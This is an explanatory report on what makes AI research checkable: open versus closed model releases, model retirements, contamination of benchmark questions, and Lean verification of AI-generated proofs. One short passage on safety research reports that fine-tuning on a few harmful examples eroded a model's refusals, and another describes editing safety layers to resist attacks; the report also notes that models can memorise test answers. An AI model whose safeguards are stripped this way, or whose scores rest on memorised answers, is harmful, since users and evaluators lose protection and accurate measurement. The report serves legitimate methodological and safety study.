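# Publishing model weights or only results: what makes AI research checkable

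## What a lab can release and what it means to repeat a result

AI labs announce their research in papers, technical reports and blog posts. The finding may be a test score, a cheaper way to train, a mathematical proof or a worrying behaviour. Nearly all of these involve a model, which is a large collection of numbers learned from data, together with the program that uses them. Some labs publish the model along with the finding, while others publish only the finding, which leaves an outside researcher who doubts it with little to examine except the text. Many releases fall between these two, and what an outsider can check depends on which parts the lab has released.

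To train a language model, a program shows it text, has it predict each next piece, and slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to make the right piece more likely. When the trained model is used, which is called inference, the weights stay fixed. A program takes in a prompt, computes how probable every possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

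### From data to a score

nanochat, a public code repository by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, is small enough to follow from end to end. Its main aim is to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, as fast as possible on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI's own training run took a week and cost about $43,000. By March 2026 the same feat took about two hours and $48 of rented hardware.

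The run starts from training data, here a public NVIDIA dataset called ClimbMix. One script downloads at least 150 files of it, and another builds the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces (tokens) that the model reads and writes. The training code then trains the model using a handful of settings, such as the number of layers (24) and the amount of text per weight. The data, training code and settings together make up the training recipe. During the run, the code writes logs, mainly of the prediction error over time. It can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, although Karpathy's command skips them. The weights at the end of the run are the finished model.

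To use a file of weights, someone has to know the architecture, meaning which computations the model performs, in what order and at what sizes. A lab can describe this in words. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) does so for the January version of its model, down to the pattern in which three layers look back over 1,024 tokens and the next over 2,048. The sizes are usually listed in a configuration file, but Karpathy's code derives them from the depth, or number of layers. The width is 64 times the depth, so a model with 24 layers has a width of 1,536. Running the model also requires inference code, the program that loads the weights and computes outputs. When a developer publishes this code as the standard to follow, it is called the reference implementation.

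All of these have to match exactly. In October 2025 a *nanochat* user who had trained a copy with 561 million weights reported that the public tokenizer files no longer matched the weights, so the download produced gibberish even though it was complete (HarleyCooper, 2025).

An evaluation harness is the software, prompts and scoring rules that turn a model's outputs into a benchmark score. The one here tests the model on 22 sets of questions and combines the results into a number called CORE, which is 0.256525 for GPT-2. The raw outputs are the model's responses to each question, which a lab can publish or discard. A results-only publication reports a score or other finding without the weights or code needed to re-run it.

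Labs release these parts in different combinations. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) released the weights of 16 models. For 48 others, which were not cleared for release, it published only the recipes, result tables and evaluation outputs. *SwaFlow* (2026) released 386 saved training states and the order of the training data, so an outsider can resume the run from any of those states.

### Degrees of access

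Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed AI systems on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. One of them, staged release, is a timetable more than a kind of access. The other five still fit the field in 2026:

- **No access.** Outsiders cannot use the model at all. The 48 models that *Physics of Language Models* covers without weights are in this position, although anyone can follow their recipes.
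- **Hosted chat.** An outsider types text and reads text back, as with ChatGPT in a browser. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that such a product may wrap the model in hidden instructions, filters and web search, and nobody outside can tell which part is responsible for an answer.
- **Programming interface.** The outsider's own software sends the prompts and may control some of the settings by which the model picks its words. OpenAI sells access of this kind. Even there, Michaelov and colleagues note, fully repeatable output is not on offer, and the company can withdraw the model. When OpenAI announced the end of its code-writing model Codex in March 2023, nearly a hundred papers had used it, by the count in Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*.
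- **Downloadable weights.** The outsider holds a copy that no one can change or retire. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is small enough that the programmer Simon Willison has an article about it running on a laptop, listed on the blog of Willison (2026).
- **Fully open.** The Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its major intermediate checkpoints, its training and evaluation code, and a list from which anyone can download the training datasets. Users must first accept a use policy. Solaiman's top level, strictly read, allows no such gate.

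In this report, a closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service, or not at all. An open-weight model has weights and inference code that outsiders can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. The label "open source" is less useful because people disagree about what it requires. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the Open Source AI Definition does not guarantee access to the training data.

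Among the downloadable models sampled in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), fuller releases were less common. Of the 41 entries, 27 offered weights with little of the development material, and 14 gave substantial access to training code and data or enough information to rebuild the model. The researchers selected the entries, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the field.

### Re-running, reproducing and replicating

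To re-run something is to execute the released parts again, whatever the outcome. Sources differ on what to call a re-run that gets the same result. A political scientist might use a downloaded model to sort speeches by topic, then publish the speeches and the code. A colleague runs the same model and code on the same speeches and gets the same table. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the current rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), calls this *reproducing* the result. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) calls it *replicating* the result, and requires new data for reproducing it.

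Researchers have long used "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed usage across disciplines and sorted it into three groups. The first, common in economics and political science, makes no distinction between the two words. The second uses "reproduce" for the minimum standard of getting the same result from the same data and methods, and "replicate" for reaching the same finding in a new study. The third reverses these meanings. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, applied this sorting to AI and then proposed their own distinction, under which rewriting an experiment's code from scratch can still count as reproducing it.

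ACM was in the third of Barba's groups in 2018, but it changed groups when it swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" to match the wider scientific community. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records the swap. A "Results Replicated" badge on an older computing paper therefore means roughly the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge on a newer one.

Under the current ACM definitions, which this report keeps, reproducing a result means obtaining it again with the original code, data or weights, and replicating it means obtaining the same finding with independently built code, data or models. A team that repeats a study of a commercial model has the original scripts, but the company may have changed the model since. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) acknowledges that such a repeat meets neither definition.

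Desai and colleagues rank replication above re-running the original code and data. They argue that sharing code and data makes repetition convenient, but trust grows when a finding survives deliberate changes to the experiment. A successful replication is the stronger evidence, because re-running faulty code repeats the fault. But Barba recounts an argument from the statistician David Donoho and colleagues that if a second team writes its own program and gets a different number, the two teams can trace the disagreement only if both have kept their code and data in a state that others can run.

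A repeated result can also count as the same without matching exactly. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a page of notes on record runs, Karpathy ran the same training command seven times in March 2026 and got CORE scores ranging from 0.25119 to 0.26765. Part of the variation in such cases comes from rounding. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains that a GPU does many additions in parallel, in an order that depends on how the hardware schedules the work. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, and small differences can grow over a long training run. The paper proposes accepting a repeat that falls within a stated tolerance. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that researchers run the model many times and compare the distributions of results. A lab that reports only one score from one run therefore leaves out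 the tolerance or distribution that a later tester needs.

### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if an outsider can run a test that would probably come out differently if the claim were false. Such a test may need many runs. The seven runs averaged 0.25714, about 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, but three of them fell below it. The standard error of that mean, which measures how far it might be from the true average by chance, is about 0.002, or three times the margin. One more run above GPT-2's score would be weak evidence, because a recipe slightly worse than GPT-2 would often produce one too. The claim is still checkable, since anyone with the money can run the command thirty times. Six days later a faster version averaged 0.2690 over five runs, which is far enough above GPT-2's score that a few repeats are enough to check it.

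Suppose a lab keeps its model closed but publishes the model's answers to every test question. Anyone can re-score the answers and find errors in the scoring, but this doesn't test whether the model produced them, because a forged file would earn the same score. (A few kinds of answer, such as a complete mathematical proof, are useful whoever wrote them.) A sceptic can test where the evaluation outputs in *Physics of Language Models* came from, even for the 48 models without weights, by retraining a model from the public recipe and comparing the results. Retraining takes much more work than opening a file, and the comparison has to allow for variation between training runs.

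Even if the weights and the test harness are public and every re-run reproduces the reported score, the model may have seen the test questions in training. Re-running the test can't reveal this, because a model that memorised the answers can score the same as one that worked them out. People usually care whether the model can solve problems of this sort, and checking that requires either fresh questions that nobody could have trained on or a search of the training data for the old ones.

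*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical problem with studying a training method on open-weight models whose data is undisclosed. If the earlier training data contained the test, rewarding the model for spurious reasons can raise its score as much as rewarding it for correct answers, and an experimenter who did not know this would credit the method for the gain. The Olmo 3 release includes the training data and a tool for finding test questions in it.

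In the last case, the obstacle to repeating a result is money. Retraining the model in Karpathy's repository costs $48. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the research that led to the final recipe. Everything needed to repeat that run is public, but hardly any university could afford to do it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release from access in *Beyond Release* because even running someone else's weights takes computing infrastructure that many people lack. For models a few steps larger, there may be only five companies in the world able to repeat the training.

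The claim is then checkable only by those five, all of which are likely to be competitors of the lab, with a motive to look for mistakes and perhaps less of one to publish what they find. Nobody else can pay for the test, so anyone who calls such a claim checkable has to say what the test costs and who can afford it.

Some tests cost less than repeating the whole training run. With saved training states like those in *SwaFlow*, a tester can re-run one stretch of the training and see whether it leads where the developers reported. A tester can also try the recipe on a much smaller model, which takes about five minutes with Karpathy's code. The second test is less reliable. Karpathy found that many improvements carried over from small models to larger ones but some did not, and concluded that a setting needs to be validated at the size where it will be used.

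## Which claims can be checked with which release

Labs often make announcements like this invented one: "Our model scores 85 on test B at a tenth of the usual cost, because of our new attention layer." (An attention layer is the part of a language model that determines which earlier pieces of text are relevant to the next one.) The announcement contains five claims: that the model once scored 85, that it would score 85 again, that it beats a rival, that it costs a tenth as much, and that the new layer is the cause. An outsider needs a different release to check each claim.

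### Five claims in one sentence

To test whether the model once scored 85, an outsider needs at least its answers and the scoring rules. Anyone who suspects that the answers are forged also has to put the questions to the model, for which API access is enough. But if the model then scores 70, the lab can reply that it has changed since the original test.

To check whether a model that scored 85 on a benchmark would do so again, an outsider has to run that exact model. The smallest release that guarantees this is the weights, the inference code and the evaluation harness, which is needed because a different prompt format can change the score by itself. Access through an interface would be enough only if the lab could show that nothing behind the interface had changed.

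To check a lab's claim that its model beats a rival, an outsider needs fixed copies of both models and has to run them through the same evaluation harness. The lab controls the release of only its own model, so if the rival is closed, it does not help much even if the lab publishes everything about its own.

A claim of "a tenth of the usual cost" could refer to running the model or training it, and in either case the lab has to say what "usual" means. Anyone with the weights and inference code can measure the running cost on a rented machine. The price of a hosted service is a poor substitute, because a company can sell below cost. The training cost can't be determined from the weights, so a tester needs the training recipe and logs, and enough money to repeat at least part of the run.

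The claim about the layer is the hardest to test. Someone has to train the model twice, once with the new layer and once with an ordinary one, keeping everything else the same. Removing the layer from the finished model doesn't test the claim, because the other weights developed alongside it and the model would probably break even if the layer had contributed nothing special. The lab therefore has to release at least the training recipe. If it trained both versions itself, it could publish the two sets of weights instead, but outsiders would have to trust that nothing else differed between the runs.

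Whether a lab's work can be checked depends on both the claim and what the lab releases. If a lab publishes its weights and harness, others can test the score and the running cost, but they still have to trust the lab's explanation for those results. A lab that releases no model can still publish a fully checkable result, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

### Versions that change or disappear

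Michaelov and colleagues turned this kind of matching into a general framework for deciding what a researcher can infer from an experiment on a closed model. They identify three obstacles, which they call the versioning, credit assignment and information restriction problems.

If a researcher tests a model in March, a reader can rely on the result in September only if the model's name still refers to the same system. The provider of a hosted product can retrain the model, change the software around it or adapt the answers to each user's past conversations. It may not announce the change, and it may give the new version to some users before others. One name can also cover several versions. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, "GPT-4o" referred to three dated versions, and the default could change with each release.

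Their main example is a test of recognising prime numbers. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4 in March 2023 and updated both in June, and the scores of the old and new versions differed by as much as 60%. Nobody can repeat that comparison through OpenAI today, because it has shut down all four versions. The last was the June 2023 GPT-4, which OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed for shutdown on 23 October 2026. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported afterwards that the old GPT-4 versions had gone offline that day.

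Companies usually announce a model's retirement in advance. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" from the announcement until the shutdown date, and it still works during that time. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much research depends on models that are due for retirement or already retired. The study covered 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main body for research on language and computing. The team used a language model to list every model run in each paper, and a hand check of 100 papers found the lists about 95% accurate. They then matched the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the companies' retirement dates, as of 24 June 2026.

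Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from these companies, 71.6% had used at least one version that was since deprecated, and 34.3% had used at least one that no longer ran. For 1,348 papers, about one in fifteen, none of these models still ran. The share of papers with at least one model that no longer runs must be higher now, because the October shutdown came four months after the count and removed the last version of the original GPT-4, which is named in 6,513 of the papers.

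These figures measure exposure to model retirements more than damage from them. Dong and colleagues did not record what each paper used the model for, so a study that used GPT-4 to label a little data counts the same as a study of GPT-4 itself. Only 14% of the mentions gave an exact version, and the team assigned papers that just wrote "GPT-4" the retirement date of the whole line. But many names, such as "ChatGPT", were too vague to match to any date, so the team treats its totals as a lower bound. A shutdown prevents anyone from reproducing a result with the original model, but it doesn't make the finding false, and another team may still replicate it with a different model.

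The time available for a re-run varies a lot between models. According to dates that Dong and colleagues compiled, the period was 29 months for the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 13 months for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and less than five months for the preview of GPT-4.5, which is less time than some peer reviews take.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 studies that had used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data. Retired models hindered the reproduction of five. One of the five had tested a way of improving the prompt when a model summarises computer code. Most of its experiments used a version of Codex that is no longer available, so they cannot be repeated. The rest used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the original paper did not state which version, so Angermeir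 and colleagues had to pick one. In their 30 repeats, the improved prompt still helped slightly with Java, but it now did worse than the plain prompt with Python and PHP, so a reader who relied on the original paper would have chosen the wrong prompt for those two languages.

A second study reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time. Fifteen repeats with the June 2023 version gave between about 46% and 55%. Because the paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", it is hard to tell whether the gap comes from the version or from something else in the set-up. Repeats came closer to the reported results for a tool that sorts the entries in software logs, where 25 of the 32 reported values fell within the range of the repeats.

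Downloaded weights solve the versioning problem because the copy does not change. By contrast, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though it kept the model available to programmers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In October a user campaigning to save GPT-4o proposed that the company publish the weights of retired models as an archive, and explicitly did not ask for the training data, the training process or internal tools, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The campaigners are attached to the model and are not trying to check research, but a researcher would need the same weights to re-run an old GPT-4o experiment.

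Open-weight models fall out of use too. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its use in research stays above half its peak. Lifespan was 23% shorter with each later release year, and release year predicted lifespan better than openness did. A paper on a three-year-old open-weight model may therefore have few readers who still use that model, but anyone who doubts the paper can run the model again if someone has kept a copy.

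### Hidden parts and missing numbers

Even if a company never changed its product, outsiders could not tell which part of it was responsible for an answer. This is called the credit assignment problem. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a language model connected to a calculator, which gets more sums right than the same model alone, so a product's high arithmetic score may reflect the calculator. The method for picking each next word from the model's probabilities also affects the text, and companies do not generally disclose it.

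This matters most when someone compares two systems. If one can search the web and the other is a bare model, a tester can't tell from their scores which language model is better. The invented lab's score of 85 would be just as hard to interpret if the lab offered its model only as a chat product. A company could solve this by also offering the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Testers can run an open-weight model without the product around it.

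The information restriction problem is that a chat product shows the words a model chose but not the probabilities of the alternatives, which many tests need. In one test, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that writes consistently with the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its top choice. A tester with the weights can compare the two probabilities directly, but a tester with only a chat window has to ask the model which word makes more sense, which partly measures how well it answers questions. Larger and more heavily tuned models have an advantage at answering questions, and closed models are often large and heavily tuned, so the substitute test may overstate their ability.

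Asking a model how confident it is runs into the same difficulty. If a doctor asks how likely a diagnosis is to be right, the model will write a percentage, but that figure may not match the probability it gave to its answer. Some programming interfaces return probabilities for the text the model produces, but when Michaelov and colleagues wrote, they knew of no current closed model that returned them for words the tester chose.

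### Six research goals

Michaelov and colleagues then judge which kinds of model are enough for each of six things a researcher might want to do. In their table, interpretability means explaining why a model behaves as it does, either from its behaviour or from its internal workings.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a thing (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
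| Generate solutions that people can verify separately | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if the provider solves versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if providers solve versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if the provider solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

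Four of the invented lab's five claims fit the framework. The claim that the model once scored 85 is an existence proof, the claim that it would do so again is an evaluation, and the claim that it beats a rival is a comparison. The claim about the layer is an attempt at explanation. Under the paper's checklist, claims about a design feature need enough information, including about the training data, to rule out other causes. The framework has no row for the cost claim because it covers how models behave, not the resources they use.

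The table is more lenient towards closed models than the text around it. The table's only condition for using a closed model in evaluation is that its versions are stable, but according to the text, the credit assignment problem threatens evaluation, among other things. The two are compatible if the table means evaluating the whole product, including its search tool. The table's "yes" for open-weight models is also generous because, as the paper notes, the test questions may have been in the training data.

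### What researchers do with weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked at how published studies have used model weights. They reviewed the most cited papers that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models and found 258 that had used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they looked at 129 papers that had used GPT-4 or Claude 3.

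All 129 papers prompted the model, meaning they sent it text and studied the reply. None fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples), although OpenAI sells a limited service for this. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model.

The open-weight papers reported seven other kinds of work. Fine-tuning was the most common, at 67%. Some 27% examined a model's internal workings, 27% compressed a model so that it needed less hardware, and 16% modified one in some other way. About 8% continued a model's general training on a large body of new text, and about 8% combined models. Three papers measured how models ran on particular hardware. Of the seven, closed models allow only fine-tuning and examination, both in restricted form. The open-weight papers contain a much wider range of experiments than the closed-model papers. The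 percentages do not show how people mostly use open-weight models, because the study left out papers that only prompted them.

Someone testing the invented lab would need to run some of these experiments. Checking the running cost, for example, requires measuring the model on known hardware. Researchers in one of the closed-model papers couldn't do this. They had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to plan a self-driving car's movements, but OpenAI's interface gave them no way to find out how long the model itself took to compute an answer, so they couldn't say whether it was fast enough for a real car.

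In safety research, the questions a team can study depend on what has been released. One team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples through OpenAI's service and found that the model became worse at refusing harmful requests. To show this, they only needed to compare its answers before and after fine-tuning. A team in Singapore wanted to know where in a model such refusals come from, which they couldn't have studied in a closed model because they would have had no access to its internals. They searched two open-weight models for the layers that mattered most for safety, edited those layers, and found that the models resisted attacks better.

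A company can also change its interface during a project. While Miller and colleagues were at work, OpenAI updated its fine-tuning service twice and cut the upload limit from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Anyone repeating an earlier experiment that used 800 megabytes of data would then have needed to ask for an exception.

### The case for studying closed models anyway

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or explaining models. Yet Dong and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers in their archive since 2023 used a closed model.

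Many researchers would answer that the best systems are closed, and that finding out what AI can do requires studying the best. Dong and colleagues defend studying closed systems on these grounds, arguing that a paper about a newly released system has to use that system because it is the object of study. Michaelov and colleagues reply that calling a system "best" is itself a comparison, with all the problems of one. They argue that nobody should take a closed model's lead at face value, or choose the model because of it, unless someone shows that hidden changes and components did not produce the lead. They do accept a high score as proof that such performance is possible, which gives open models a target, though an unstable one.

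This reply is strong when a ranking depends on a difference of a few points. It is weaker when the lead is large and many groups have measured it on different tests, because accidents of version or set-up would have to favour the same product every time. Even then, the tests measure the product with all its tools, and the language model inside may account for only part of the lead.

The conclusion also treats stability as something a closed model either has or lacks. Michaelov and colleagues ask for exact versions, lasting access and assurances that outsiders can trust, and they know of no company that provides all of this. But OpenAI sells dated versions and promises not to change them in ways that affect the output. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well it keeps that promise. Others can check a score from a dated version until that version is shut down. If several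 groups do so and agree, their agreement still counts after the model is gone.

Dong and colleagues want every paper on a hosted model to include a plan for that day. The plan can be to publish the model's raw outputs, to name an open-weight substitute and report its score, or to admit that an exact repeat will be impossible. One person has already asked on OpenAI's developer forum for archived outputs from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

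Cost is another reason to use closed models, since running a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill. Michaelov and colleagues answer that saving money on an experiment isn't worthwhile if it supports no reliable conclusions. They add that many companies now host open-weight models at low prices, which they think also solves the versioning problem.

Using open-weight models does not always make a study easy to repeat. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, chose four open-weight models because their weights are fixed, but sent the questions to hosted copies. One of the four, a Qwen model from April 2025, ran at reduced numerical precision, which can change the answers. Some of the questions for that model went to a copy with "2507" in its name, which suggests July 2025, although Hung describes the weights as the same. Hung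 requested another model by a label ending in "latest", which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. Because Hung recorded all of this, a reader can work out roughly which files to download. A study that reported only the four model names would be about as hard to repeat as one on a closed model.

The last objection is that people use products, not bare models. Someone who studies how ChatGPT affects its users can't substitute a model those users have never used. Michaelov and colleagues agree, and say that research on how AI affects people and society should generally study the systems people actually use and explain that choice. Hidden tools and filters don't undermine such a study, because they are part of what people use. They don't undermine research on harm either, because even one instance of dangerous advice from a product matters, whichever component was responsible.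 But the versioning problem remains, so the date of the experiment becomes part of the finding. A study of ChatGPT from January 2026 describes a product that still offered GPT-4o, which ChatGPT had dropped by the end of February.

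## Proofs that can be checked without the model

People can check a mathematical proof without the weights of the model that wrote it, or any access to that model. If each step follows from the earlier ones, the theorem is true whoever wrote the proof. This is why Michaelov and colleagues accept using closed models to produce solutions that people can verify separately.

Verifying a long proof can still take years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired proof grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. AI models write research proofs much faster than experts can read them. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions*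 (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. On paper, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line: if the numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n). In Lean, the author first writes the statement, using a definition of "even", and then proves it in very small steps. One step replaces the two numbers with 2m and 2n, another applies the distributive law, and a third matches the result to the definition. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows a fixed set of logical rules.

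Hardly anyone writes long proofs at that level of detail. Authors, human or AI, use commands called tactics, which search for the small steps and fill them in. Tactics are complicated programs and may have bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a buggy tactic normally leads to a rejected proof, not a false theorem. A reader has to trust only a few standard axioms and the kernel, which is small enough that specialists have written independent versions of it. Lean can also list everything a theorem assumes, including any gaps the author left or axioms they added. Unlike forged benchmark answers, which can fool a reader, a forged proof that passes the kernel is still valid.

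Until recently, the obstacle was translating ordinary proofs into Lean, which took experts a long time and which AI did badly. In May 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the translation worked. Quanta Magazine reports that by 9 November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. Labs therefore have less excuse than a year earlier for publishing a proof without a formal version.

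### What a reader still has to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to read that statement to check that it matches the headline claim. Small slips can change its meaning. For example, if an author declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its condition. The kernel accepts a proof that "every natural number below zero is prime" because no natural number is below zero.

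Mistakes like these occur in practice. Google DeepMind invites outsiders to report and fix "misformalisations" in *Formal Conjectures*, its library of conjectures written in Lean. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes a copy of miniF2F, OpenAI's set of formal competition problems, as having "corrections to formalizations".

A theorem's formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof. One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved that month, places all the zeros that matter on the centre line of a vertical strip. The paper proves that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced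 math* that the formal statement takes nine lines. It uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean users build on. They see little room for rigging in the statement, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the computer check.

Wording matters in describing OpenAI's best-known proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a proof that it can, with a Lean version. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that the proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force. The official problem accepts such a breakdown as a solution, so "solved" is correct, but the proof doesn't show that a fluid left to itself can break down, as a reader might assume from the headlines.

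### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub. They came from the same unreleased internal model as the Navier–Stokes proof. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results and that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems.

OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many" of the proofs, with more to follow. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's figure is about a third, perhaps because it counted papers instead of results or used first-day figures. A *Scientific American* report, reprinted in part in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), describes the Lean-verified results as "all but certain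 to be correct". For these, readers need only check that the statements match the original problems, which nobody had yet confirmed as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues.

Experts have to read the other results to check them, as with Helfgott's proof. OpenAI warned that some might have problems and promised to fix them quickly and keep every earlier version public. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues rightly consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics, but these 17 are only the ones found in four days, when few people could have read much of the material.

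An unchecked paper can also weaken others that rely on it. One 62-page manuscript deals with a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those results by 10 October, so a reader who found no fault in the manuscript would still have two more papers to check.

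### Claims about the model

OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chat service. These claims about how the model found the proofs could be false even if every theorem were true, so checking the proofs in Lean can't confirm them.

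If a single prompt was enough, this kind of work has become routine. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to the report carried by Slashdot. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, also attributes the single-prompt claim to the company, so the two reports are not independent evidence for it.

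The repository supports the claim only in part. It contains the prompts for ten of the proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A reader can inspect the prompts for hints, such as a suggested method, but can't run them on the model. The prompts also don't show how many earlier attempts failed, or whether somebody picked the best of several runs. The summaries condense the attempts, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling them "reasoning traces". OpenAI names two results that did not follow the standard procedure. One is the zeta paper, whose text a person edited for readability, and the other is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry.

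Outsiders have only OpenAI's estimate of the cost, with no logs to check it against. Leech and colleagues convert the three hours, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000 per result, and conclude that OpenAI can't have used a swarm of agents like the one it used for Navier–Stokes. That follows if OpenAI's estimate is right, but it isn't independent evidence that only one agent did the work.

The average also covers only the results, not the failed attempts. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 results, which would cost between $1,100 and $11,000 at the same rough prices. OpenAI published a similar figure in August, when it announced ten results at less than $2,000 each. Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

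In October OpenAI gave the total number of problems attempted, 4,000. It counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those attempted. Including the 27% that settle special cases raises the rate to 8.4%, and counting all 372 raises it to 9.3%. Subtracting the three withdrawn proofs would lower the rate, as would errors that nobody has found yet. The true rate could also be higher, if the model had solved problems that OpenAI was still checking or chose not to publish.

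Even a correct count of successes would mean little unless readers knew how OpenAI chose the problems and how many times the model tried each one. A model will solve more problems if it gets ten attempts at each instead of one. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The second set of problems may have been harder, so a lower rate now would not show that the model had got worse. To calculate a meaningful rate, an outsider would need the full list of problems, with the number of attempts and the outcome for each, and they would need to run the model to verify that rate.

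Researchers can use models other than OpenAI's to test the weaker claim that AI systems can find proofs like these at all. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reproduced about half of the ten August results with a publicly available model within days of OpenAI's announcement. Given that timing, the model is unlikely to have learned the proofs in training, although it could have found them online if it had web access. The experiment makes it more believable that an AI produced OpenAI's results, but it reveals little about how OpenAI's own model reached them or what that cost.

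### The advisory group's guidelines

Mathematicians had asked for more information before the October release. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explains that the members take no pay from AI companies and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. They have no power over what a company does with their advice.

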